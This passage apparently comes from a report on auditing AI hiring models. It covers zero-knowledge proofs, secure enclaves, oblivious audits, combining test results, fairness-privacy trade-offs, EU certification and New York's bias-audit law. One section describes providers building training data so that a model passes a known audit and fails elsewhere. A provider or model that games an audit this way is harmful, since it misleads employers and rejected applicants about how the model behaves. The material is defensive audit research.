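P(caught) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

To make a gap of 7 points look like 5, the provider needs an ε of 0.02. A sample of 300 men and 300 women then gives the auditor at least a 95% chance of catching the provider, however many people applied. The method assumes that the provider, the applicants and the auditor don't collude, and that the provider can't invent applicants, since it could then improve its figures by adding fake women whom the model selects.

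### What a proof about the hiring model would show

Version 3 selects 45% of the men and 38% of the women in the audit set, so its provider could not prove that the gap is below 0.05 on those 2,000 people. But if the provider chose the records, it could produce a valid proof with the hand-picked sample of 400 people described earlier, in which the gap is zero.

The proof would show that the committed model gives those decisions on those 400 records. It would not show that the records resemble the employer's applicants, that they describe real people, or that the employer uses the committed model.

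Sampling error remains even if the auditor chooses the records at random. Suppose version 4 selects 450 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women. The provider can prove that the gap on these people is below 5 points, since it is 3. For the wider population, however, the upper limit at 95% confidence is:

3 + 1.645 × 2.2 = 6.6 points

The provider has therefore not shown that the gap among all applicants is below 5 points.

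A provider that knows the audit set in advance can do much worse damage. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) constructed training data so that a model would pass a known audit and fail elsewhere. One model was over 99% accurate on the audit set and less than 30% accurate on new cases from the same population. The attack doesn't break the cryptography, because the provider does train the model on the committed data. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable, some only if the auditor uses public data.

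Their remedy is for the provider to commit to the model and its training data before the auditor draws test cases that are independent of both. The auditor can't reuse those cases once the provider has seen them. They consider Franzese and colleagues' method resistant to the attack because it checks the decisions that real applicants receive.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does not use an audit set. It calculates an upper limit on the gap between groups' average predicted probabilities from the model's weights and a few population statistics, such as each group's average for every feature. A census could supply these statistics, but an employer's applicants may differ from the general population. A cut-off can also turn a small gap in average probabilities into a larger gap in selection rates.

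### Model sizes and proving times

Proving a decision takes far longer than making it. For a logistic regression with 110 parameters, Scaramuzza and colleagues needed about 0.6 seconds to prove a decision that the model makes in about 5 millionths of a second. But the size of the models that provers can handle has grown quickly. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proved individual fairness for very small neural networks, while recent systems can prove the output of large language models.

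*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM. Solberg built a faster system, described in *Sable* (2026), and *Maverick* (2026) gives figures for Anthropic's FlashProve. The tests used different hardware, so the times in the table show what is feasible but do not rank the systems. Tokens are the words or parts of words that a language model processes.

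| What the provider proves | Model | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | Logistic regression, 110 parameters | 0.6 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| One decision | Image network, 3.5 million parameters | 7.8 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| Individual fairness of one decision (FairProof) | Neural network, 130 parameters | 236 seconds | Franzese and colleagues |
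| Gap within a tolerance on 45,222 census records | Logistic regression | 157 seconds | Franzese and colleagues |
| Upper limit on the gap | Neural network, 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | Zhang and colleagues |
| One run of the model (zkLLM) | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| A sequence of 4,096 tokens | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds | Solberg |
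| One token after a prompt of 1,024 (FlashProve) | Llama 4, 400.7 billion parameters | 58.8 seconds | *Maverick* |

Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At that rate, proofs for 2,000 applications of this length would cost about $128 and take one graphics processor about two days. An audit of this size is affordable, but proving every decision of a busy hiring service might not be. Scaramuzza and colleagues show that proving a random 1 in 1,000 decisions cuts the average time to about 1.5 milliseconds per decision for their smallest model, although the other decisions then have much weaker protection.

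Solberg's proofs have two limits for an auditor of language models. First, they are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public. Second, they apply to a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, rather than to the original. The two versions agreed on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text, so the employer has to run the whole-number version for the proof to be relevant.

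FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it proves only one token. This could be enough for a one-word decision, such as "select" or "reject", but not for a written recommendation.

*Certified but Private* (2026) presents a system that proves a robustness guarantee for a neural network without revealing the network's parameters.

### Proofs about training data and training runs

The earlier test for job advertisements in a collection of 5 billion documents depended on the random sample coming from the provider's data. The provider can supply evidence of this with a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the provider hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. The provider publishes the root before the auditor chooses any documents. For each chosen document, the provider gives the auditor the text and about 33 other hashes, from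 which the auditor can recalculate the root. If the result matches the published root, the document belongs to the collection the provider committed to by publishing it.

The provider might still have trained the model on other data. A zero-knowledge proof of training addresses this by showing that a stated training procedure, run on the committed data, produces the committed model. For the hiring model, such a proof could show that the training program used the weights from reweighing.

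Franzese and colleagues describe Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a provider trained a decision tree with a particular fair algorithm. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe ZKAudit, which handles an image classifier and a recommendation model and can also prove properties of the training data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training to language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. For a single 512-token test, proving took 16 to 131 seconds, and committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. These times do not measure how long it would take to prove a complete training run.

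A correct proof of training does not help if the provider made up the data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) points out that work in this area assumes authenticated data, which the provider cannot invent or alter. An employer could meet this condition by signing its application records before sending them to the provider. Signing would not remove any bias from the past hiring decisions in those records.

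### Secure hardware that signs the audit

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer whose contents are shielded even from the computer's owner. A secure chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a record of the software that the enclave has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and test data.
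2. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a record of both.
3. The provider and the auditor check the signature, then send the encrypted model, test program and test data to the enclave.
4. The enclave hashes all three, runs the test and produces a result.
5. The chip signs a record that links the hashes to the result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
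6. In deployment, a second enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the log. It returns each answer with a signed record that links the answer to the audited model.

The last step closes the deployment gap if users check the signatures. The provider never sees the test data, and the auditor never sees the weights, but everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, including side channels, which reveal secrets through traces such as timing. Running the audit on hardware from several vendors makes a false result harder to produce, but a single broken enclave could then leak the model.

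The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, with its numbers stored in 4 bits to save memory. Running the model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 for a more precise version on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

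They also suggest auditing a compressed model instead of the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from the full one. This is risky for a fairness audit because compression alone can reverse the verdict, as it did in Zhang and Chu's experiments.

AI companies have their own reasons to develop this technology. Anthropic describes Confidential Inference, a set of tools that lets only servers proven to be trustworthy read users' data. The company's stated aims include protecting its model weights from theft.

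### Hiding the test cases from the provider

An oblivious audit stops the provider from learning which cases the auditor is checking. In the protocol of Godinot and colleagues, the provider and auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the table of answers. The auditor then draws a random sample of the cases and looks up their answers by private information retrieval, a method for reading a database entry without revealing which one.

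To read an entry, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at that entry's position and 0 everywhere else. The provider multiplies the table by this list without decrypting it, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. The commitment lets the auditor check that the provider hasn't changed the table since.

Suppose the auditor samples 200 men and 200 women from the 2,000 applicants and tolerates a gap of 5 points between the two groups. A provider that knew the sample could bring the gap within tolerance by changing 4 of the 400 answers, or 1%. If it doesn't know the sample, it could bring the overall gap down to 5 points by changing 1% of all 2,000 answers, but a random sample would still show a larger gap about half the time. To improve its odds, the provider might remove the gap entirely, which takes 70 changes, or 3.5%. With 50 known cases that the provider can't recognise, the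 auditor's chance of catching a false answer is about 40% if the provider changes 1% of answers and 83% if it changes 3.5%.

In experiments by Godinot and colleagues, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of detection. It rose from 68% to 90% for race in the COMPAS data, with 50 known cases, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% on a hate-speech dataset with a small gap and a small minority group.

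The provider runs its model as usual, so the method works for models of any size. A 128-kilobyte table can hold about a million yes-or-no decisions, and looking up one answer takes about a millisecond.

The protocol does not show which model produced the table. The provider could fill the table with answers from a fairer model, and only the known real decisions would expose the difference. The candidates also have to resemble the people who will apply. An auditor who needs stronger evidence could have the provider commit to its model before they agree on the candidates, and then require zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of the table's entries and of later decisions.

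## From test results to a certificate

An employer deciding whether to use the hiring model needs one answer, but the audit produces a separate result for each claim. Someone has to combine these results, and the answer can depend on the method they use.

### Rules for combining results

Averaging the scores for each property can hide a failure. If each were scored from 0 to 100, a model with 100 for bias, mitigation and privacy but 0 for robustness would average 75, the same as a model with 75 for everything. The first model's good privacy would not help an applicant it rejected because of the wording of a CV. The weights in the average would also be arbitrary, because there is no common unit for comparing a selection gap of so many points with a doubling of epsilon. A provider that knew the results could choose weights that lifted its model over the pass mark.

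It is better to give each claim its own verdict and issue a certificate only if the model passes on all of them. How often this rule goes wrong depends on the burden of proof. Suppose the auditor tests the four properties in three groups each, which makes 12 tests, and the tests are independent. If the auditor has to prove a breach at the 5% level, and one breach means failure, a model exactly at every tolerance has this chance of at least one false alarm:

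1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The Bonferroni correction would test each claim at 5% ÷ 12 = 0.42%.

If the provider has to prove every claim, the auditor doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, but compliant models will often fail. A compliant model with an 80% chance of passing each of 12 tests has only a 0.8¹² = 7% chance of passing them all. To raise that to 80%, it needs a 98.2% chance on each test, which requires slightly more than twice as many people per test.

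Repeated attempts also increase the chance of passing by luck. A model whose true gap equals the tolerance has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with fresh data. The audit plan should therefore state in advance which claims count, who bears the burden of proof, how the auditor will correct for multiple tests and how many attempts the provider gets.

### A verdict for the hiring model

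The provider has to prove each claim in the table with 95% confidence. The auditor added the last row because the provider's bias claim covers only qualified applicants.

| Claim about version 3 | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bias: the model selects qualified women at a rate at most 5 points below qualified men | Measured gap of zero; the true gap could be up to 4.4 points | Pass |
| Bias mitigation: among applicants whom the panel rates as qualified, the share labelled "hire" is at most 2 points lower for women, and the gap is at most a quarter of its earlier size | Gap of 32.7 points before relabelling and 1.6 after | Pass |
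| Robustness: rewording changes fewer than 1% of decisions in each language group | 1% for first-language writers, 3% for second-language writers | Fail |
| Privacy: the named attack identifies at most 2% of people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of outsiders | 1.5% identified, but the outsiders applied a year later than the people in the training data | Not shown |
| Impact ratio of at least 0.8 | 0.84, with a lower limit of 0.77 | Not shown |

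The mitigation figures come from the 1,000 training records described earlier, in which the panel rated 160 women and 315 men as qualified. Of these, 100 women and 300 men originally had the label "hire". Suppose relabelling raised the numbers to 157 and 314. The panel reviewed every record, so the result has no sampling error, but it depends on the panel's judgement.

The auditor refuses the certificate whether a claim fails or is not shown, but what the provider has to do next depends on which it was. The robustness claim failed, so the provider must change the model to pass. The privacy claim was not shown, so the provider may only need a better test, with outsiders who applied in the same year as the people in the training data. An employer who read "not shown" as "fail" would wrongly conclude that the model leaks.

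If the provider builds version 4 to handle reworded CVs better, the two passes do not carry over to it. The auditor has to test every claim again, because improving one property can damage another.

### When improving one property harms another

Adversarial training, a common way to make a model more robust, involves altering records to mislead the model and then training it on the altered versions. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, applied it to models that predict whether people in American census data earn more than $50,000. They also tried adding a limit on the gap in selection rates. The table gives their averages for logistic regression. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and on everyone else. The gaps are the men's rate minus the women's on unaltered records.

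| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with a gap limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 76.5% | 74.0% | 69.1% |
| Balanced accuracy under attack | 64.1% | 71.9% | 67.3% |
| Gap in selection rates | 19.0 points | 18.5 points | 9.1 points |
| Gap in true positive rates | 12.2 points | 17.3 points | −3.0 points |

Adversarial training made the model more robust and left the selection gap almost unchanged, but the gap in true positive rates grew by 5 points. That increase is uncertain because it comes from three runs whose results varied by 4 to 5 points. In a small neural network, the same gap rose only from 8.0 to 8.7 points. Adversarial training also improved fairness under attack. Attacks widened the selection gap by 4.9 points in the ordinary logistic regression, but by only 0.7 points in the adversarially trained one.

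The gap limit halved the difference in selection rates but lowered accuracy by about 5 points. It also reversed the gap in true positive rates, which now disadvantaged men, to −3.0 points in logistic regression and −8.7 points in the neural network. A provider that fixed one fairness measure this way could fail on another.

*GF-Score* (2026) credits Benz and colleagues with the first measurements of uneven robustness, in 2021. They found that after adversarial training, accuracy under attack could vary by more than 30 points between classes, a difference that an average can hide. This was not evidence of discrimination, because the classes were the answers a model could give, not protected groups.

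Private training can do greater harm. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with and without differential privacy on data about bank customers, defendants and medical care. Private training reduced the success of membership inference to roughly chance for almost every subgroup. But without bias mitigation, it also reduced accuracy by 25 to 55 points among people whose correct label was favourable. In one experiment on the bank data, accuracy for these people fell below 5%, both for customers under 25 and for those over 25. Accuracy rose for people whose correct label was unfavourable.

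Those private models had almost stopped predicting the favourable outcome. A hiring model that did the same would reject nearly every qualified applicant, so both groups' true positive rates, and the gap between them, would be close to zero. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that private training often improved fairness measures by making the model worse for everyone. The losses also affected privileged groups, so a small protected group is not always the one harmed.

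Models leaked more about members of small groups, whichever attack or bias mitigation the researchers used. A record has more influence on a model when few others resemble it, and in their simplified analysis the trace it leaves is proportional to 1 ÷ group size. An average attack rate of 1.5% could therefore hide a much higher rate for a small ethnic minority. An auditor should report privacy results by group, like selection rates.

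In 2019, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that differentially private training reduced accuracy more for underrepresented groups. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) identifies three sources of this inequality: differences between groups in how strong the useful features are, imbalance in the data, and gradient clipping, which can remove more of what the model would learn from unusual records than from typical ones.

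Later evidence is more mixed. According to *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), de Oliveira and colleagues found in 2023 that earlier studies had reused training settings chosen for non-private models. With settings chosen for private training, the unequal effect did not necessarily appear, though choosing them on private data uses some of the privacy budget. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) reproduces results by Pannekoek and Spigler on census data. Their private and fair network was 83.0% accurate with a gap of 4.8 points, compared with 84.1% and 13.1 points for an ordinary network. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) found on five datasets that stronger privacy went with smaller gaps between groups but worse performance.

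A calculation by Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, shows why the results can go either way. They measure how easily the best possible model could separate people with positive and negative labels within a group. For bell-curve data, the formula is:

separability = (distance between the two averages)² ÷ [8 × (variance + noise)]

In one of the paper's examples, the two groups have distances of 16.5 and 3.3 and variances of 5.9 and 0.30. Without noise, their separabilities are 5.8 and 4.5, a difference of 1.3. Adding noise with a variance of 1 lowers them to 4.9 and 1.0, which increases the difference to 3.9. In another example, with distances of 5.5 and 1.0 and variances of 0.72 and 0.36, the same noise reduces the difference from 4.9 to 2.1. The analysis assumes a separate model for each group and noise added to the data, not to the training steps,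 so it doesn't predict how DP-SGD would affect a real hiring model.

Auditors have no general rule for predicting how a conflict between properties will turn out, so they have to test all four on the same finished version and report the results by group. If a provider shows good privacy in one version and small gaps between groups in another, it has not shown that any single version has both.

### What the report must state

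| Item | Entry for the hiring model |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 3, with a hash that covers the weights, the cut-off and any instructions |
| Population | People who applied for this employer's office jobs in 2026 |
| Results | Every claim, its tolerance and its result by group, including failures and earlier attempts |
| Access | What the auditor received, and who chose the test cases |
| Tests left undone | No search for wordings that get unqualified applicants selected; no results for older applicants or people with disabilities |
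| Relationships | Who paid for the audit, and any other work the auditor did for the provider |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027 |
| Changes that force a new audit | A new version, cut-off or set of instructions; an update to an outside model; use for other jobs or regions; a marked change in who applies |

Auditors should list the tests they did not run next to the verdict. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in the market for careful reports, but the warning does not depend on that interest.

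Existing schemes set very different expiry dates. *Article 44* of the EU AI Act allows certificates to last up to four years for uses listed in Annex III and five for products covered by EU safety law. Desai describes a private scheme for AI agents that combines an accountants' review of a company's controls with technical tests every quarter. Four years would be too long for a hiring model that relies on an outside language model, because the supplier might replace the language model several times in that period. An expiry date about a year after the audit would let the auditor retest the hiring model on data from the next year's applicants.

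Some changes should end a certificate early. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same organisation keeps using the system. If a system continues to learn, changes that its provider planned and documented at the first assessment are exempt. The exemption is reasonable if the documents set limits on the changes, such as a maximum gap between groups. A statement that "the model will be retrained monthly" would set no such limit.

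### What existing schemes certify

A company can hold an AI certificate without anyone having tested its model.

| Scheme | Object examined | What it leaves open for the hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system for AI: its policies, responsibilities and procedures | Whether any particular model meets a claim |
| EN 18286 | A provider's quality management system under the AI Act | Whether version 3 passed the tests that the system requires |
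| Notified-body assessment under Annex VII of the Act | The quality management system and the technical documentation of one AI system | Much of the Act's third-party route, because it doesn't apply to hiring |
| A product audit against published claims | One version of one model | Everything outside the claims, population and dates |

EN 18286 is the quality management standard that the Official Journal cited in October. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. The draft text in CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) covers verification and validation, data management, changes to systems and monitoring after sale. It also maps its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already has a management system built to one standard can reuse parts of it for the other.

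EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. CEN and CENELEC, which wrote the standard, say in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that it "changes everything". But a provider can follow it fully, test the hiring model and record that rewording changes 3% of decisions for second-language writers, and there would still be no European standard that establishes whether 3% is too many.

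### Self-assessment and notified bodies

A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products before they go on sale. Hiring and credit models do not need one because, under Article 43, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include employment and credit, assess their own systems. In the procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks the design and development process against that documentation. None of these steps involves an outside assessor, so an employer who wants an independent audit of a hiring model has to ask for it in the contract.

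Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are in point 1 and have stricter rules. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body. EN 18286 covers only quality management, so in mid-October 2026 providers could not yet qualify for self-assessment of these systems through standards.

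AI in products such as machinery or medical devices follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a third-party assessor. Where the product law lets manufacturers avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards, they may do so only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements.

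The Commission can later extend third-party assessment to hiring and credit, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Capacity is currently an obstacle, since the European Union cited delays in national assessment frameworks as one reason for postponing the Act's duties.

### Who approves auditors and who pays them

National authorities designate notified bodies and report them to the Commission. Bodies that already assess products under other EU laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. For voluntary certificates, a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or COFRAC in France, similarly checks that a certifier is competent and impartial. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports one such accreditation from July.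 This accreditation covers certifying organisations, so it is not evidence that Aprio can measure an impact ratio or run a membership inference attack.

In the United States, a White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits leading AI companies to outside assessments. Desai objects that the accord does not define who may carry them out, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and accreditation where appropriate. Established firms like hers could meet these conditions more easily than a small research group. That is a reason to examine each condition separately, since disclosure costs a small auditor very little but accreditation may be expensive.

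The provider usually pays for the assessment. Under the Act, a biometrics provider that needs a notified body can normally choose any of them, so a body known for strictness may lose business. The Omnibus has a better arrangement for systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays the fee, but the body depends on the Commission for the assignment and can lose it by doing poor work. An industry association or a group of employers could do the same for hiring models by choosing the auditor and billing the provider.

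### Whether anyone can certify a model yet

Before the AI Act became law, staff of the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit called certification "impossible due to the absence of established criteria" for considering an algorithm acceptable, in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Algorithm Audit*. A certifier would have to weigh discrimination law, data protection law and technical quality together, and no technical standard can settle when treating people differently becomes discrimination. They want panels that include the people affected to decide such questions case by case and in public. Algorithm Audit runs such panels, so it too is recommending its own method.

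Europe has since gained a standard for quality management, but the draft standard on bias still lets the provider choose the measure and the tolerance. Measurement is also a problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

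These arguments defeat a certificate that declares a model fair, safe or trustworthy, but they are much weaker against one that attests a single claim, such as that version 3 selected qualified women among 2026 office applicants at a rate no more than 5 percentage points below the rate for men. An auditor can establish this without deciding what fairness is. A buyer can compare it with the same claim about a rival model, and a rejected applicant's lawyer can try to refute it.

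The usefulness of a limited certificate depends on who chose the claim. If the provider could choose which results to certify, it would publish the two passes in the verdict table and leave out the failure on reworded CVs. The auditor should therefore agree to a limited certificate only if the same page gives the verdict on every claim tested, and if someone other than the provider helped choose those claims.

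## What New York's mandatory bias audits have shown

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021, also makes employers publish the results, so researchers have been able to see what the required audits look like in practice.

### What the law requires

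An employer may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote in New York City only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced this rule since 5 July 2023.

If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool and post a summary on its website, including the number of applicants left out because their sex or race is unknown. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, although Wright and colleagues point out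 that the law doesn't specify whether a violation is a tool, an applicant or a job advertisement.

The law sets no pass mark. For the invented hiring model, the audit would report an impact ratio of 0.84 for women and 0.51 for minority women, since the law also covers combinations of sex and race. The employer could publish both figures and keep using the model, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The audit would not have to cover age or disability, or show how often the model rejects qualified people.

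### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so they searched employers' careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, auditors' websites, and lists compiled by other researchers. After hundreds of hours they had 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers could check their data against it.

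| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| The audit used records of real applicants | 75% of reports |
| The audit used "test data", meaning any other data | 16% of reports |
| The type of data was unclear | 9% of reports |
| At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio was above 1 | 54% of audits |
| Race or sex was unknown for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| Researchers could not find the date the employer first used the tool | 86% of audits |
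| Researchers could not identify the job | 62% of audits |

The law allows test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Such results provide almost no evidence of how the tool treats real applicants.

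Audits based on real records can also be uninformative, because the law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. The pooled data may include few or none of an employer's own applicants, and readers usually couldn't tell how many. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share results from the same analyses. If one of those employers set a much higher cut-off than the others, the shared figures would not show the effect on its applicants.

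More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible when each group is compared with the most selected one, as the law requires. Auditors disagreed about how to interpret the rule, mostly about which groups could serve as the comparison, so two reports could give different ratios for the same data.

Some companies made claims that their audits could not support. One dashboard marked every result green using only test data. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

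### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Applicants can decline to state their race or sex, and in several audits this information was missing for more than half of the people. The auditor has to report how many people have missing information, but not how many of them the tool selected.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds on each impact ratio, assuming everyone with unknown details belonged to the group in question. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. For Pacific Islanders and Native Americans, who often had few or no recorded applicants, even a small number of missing answers meant the ratio could take almost any value.

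The assumption is extreme, as the researchers acknowledge, because the missing people are unlikely to all come from one group. When they instead assumed that people with unknown details were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the share of ratios that could have been below 0.8 fell to 28%. The true figure depends on who declined to answer, which the published audits don't show. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also be required to publish the selection rate for people of unknown race or sex. The tool's records already contain this information, and publishing it would rule out many of the extreme cases.

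### How the city enforced the law

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants rarely know enough to complain. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same model and only one would be covered. An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

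Researchers had 155 students check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants during the law's first months. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* describes an earlier search that found published results from only five companies. These numbers are low for a city where many large employers use hiring software, but they don't show how many employers broke the law.

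The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

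The department had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible breaches. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the possible breaches concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The department had neither used its own workbook for such reviews nor consulted the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells audits under the law and had produced a fifth of the reports in the 2025 study.

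The 17 possible breaches have not been proven. But the review probably missed the most serious cases, which are employers that should have published an audit and didn't, because its 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published one.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding breaches that no one has complained about. It also said it might investigate some of the 17 possible breaches, but not all of them.

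The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It says algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The City Council held a hearing on AI on 5 October 2026, and Tomkowitz's comments on it for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (2026), list ten bills.

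More staff could solve some of the problems the Comptroller found, such as lost complaints and superficial reviews, but would not make the published ratios much more informative, because the law lets audits use pooled data and test data.

### Why most published ratios are above 0.8

In the 13 distinct audit reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. That seems to conflict with the later finding that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, but the two figures count different things. A complete audit can contain 23 ratios: 2 for sex, 7 for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations. If each ratio had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, an audit with 20 ratios would have at least one below 0.8 more than half the time:

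1 − 0.96²⁰ = 56%

The calculation shows that the two studies' figures are compatible, although ratios within an audit aren't really independent and the studies used different samples. Most individual ratios pass the four-fifths rule, but about half of all audits include at least one group that fails it.

The high share of passing ratios may mean that the tools treat groups fairly. Vendors have a strong incentive to keep their ratios above 0.8, because employers know the four-fifths rule well. In the 2025 study, all the ratios below 0.8 involved race or combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate, while the other 59% showed no clear pattern. Some of the low ratios, especially for small groups, may be due to chance. But so much data is missing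 that the high ratios are weak evidence of fairness.

Selective publication could also raise the share. An employer that dislikes its results can decide that the tool falls outside the law, or keep the audit private and risk a fine. Publishing is also risky, because an applicant might use a low ratio as evidence in a discrimination claim. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 but could find 2024 successors for only 13 of them. The other employers may have stopped using the tool, skipped the audit or hidden a bad result. But half of the published audits contain a low ratio, so employers don't hide every bad result.

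Gerchick and colleagues also summarise a 2024 study by Groves and colleagues, who interviewed auditors working under the law and analysed public comments on its rules. The auditors had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law left so much room for interpretation that dishonest companies could choose favourable data or comply only on paper. The comments showed how industry lobbying had shaped the law's definition of the tools it covers.

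The measure itself is another explanation. For tools that give scores, the law compares the shares of each group above the median, but few employers interview half of all applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women receive scores that follow bell curves with the same spread, and the men's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. The impact ratio then depends on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Impact ratio |
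|---|---|---|---|
| Median, as the law requires | 550 | 450 | 0.82 |
| Top 10%, as an employer might use | 122 | 78 | 0.64 |

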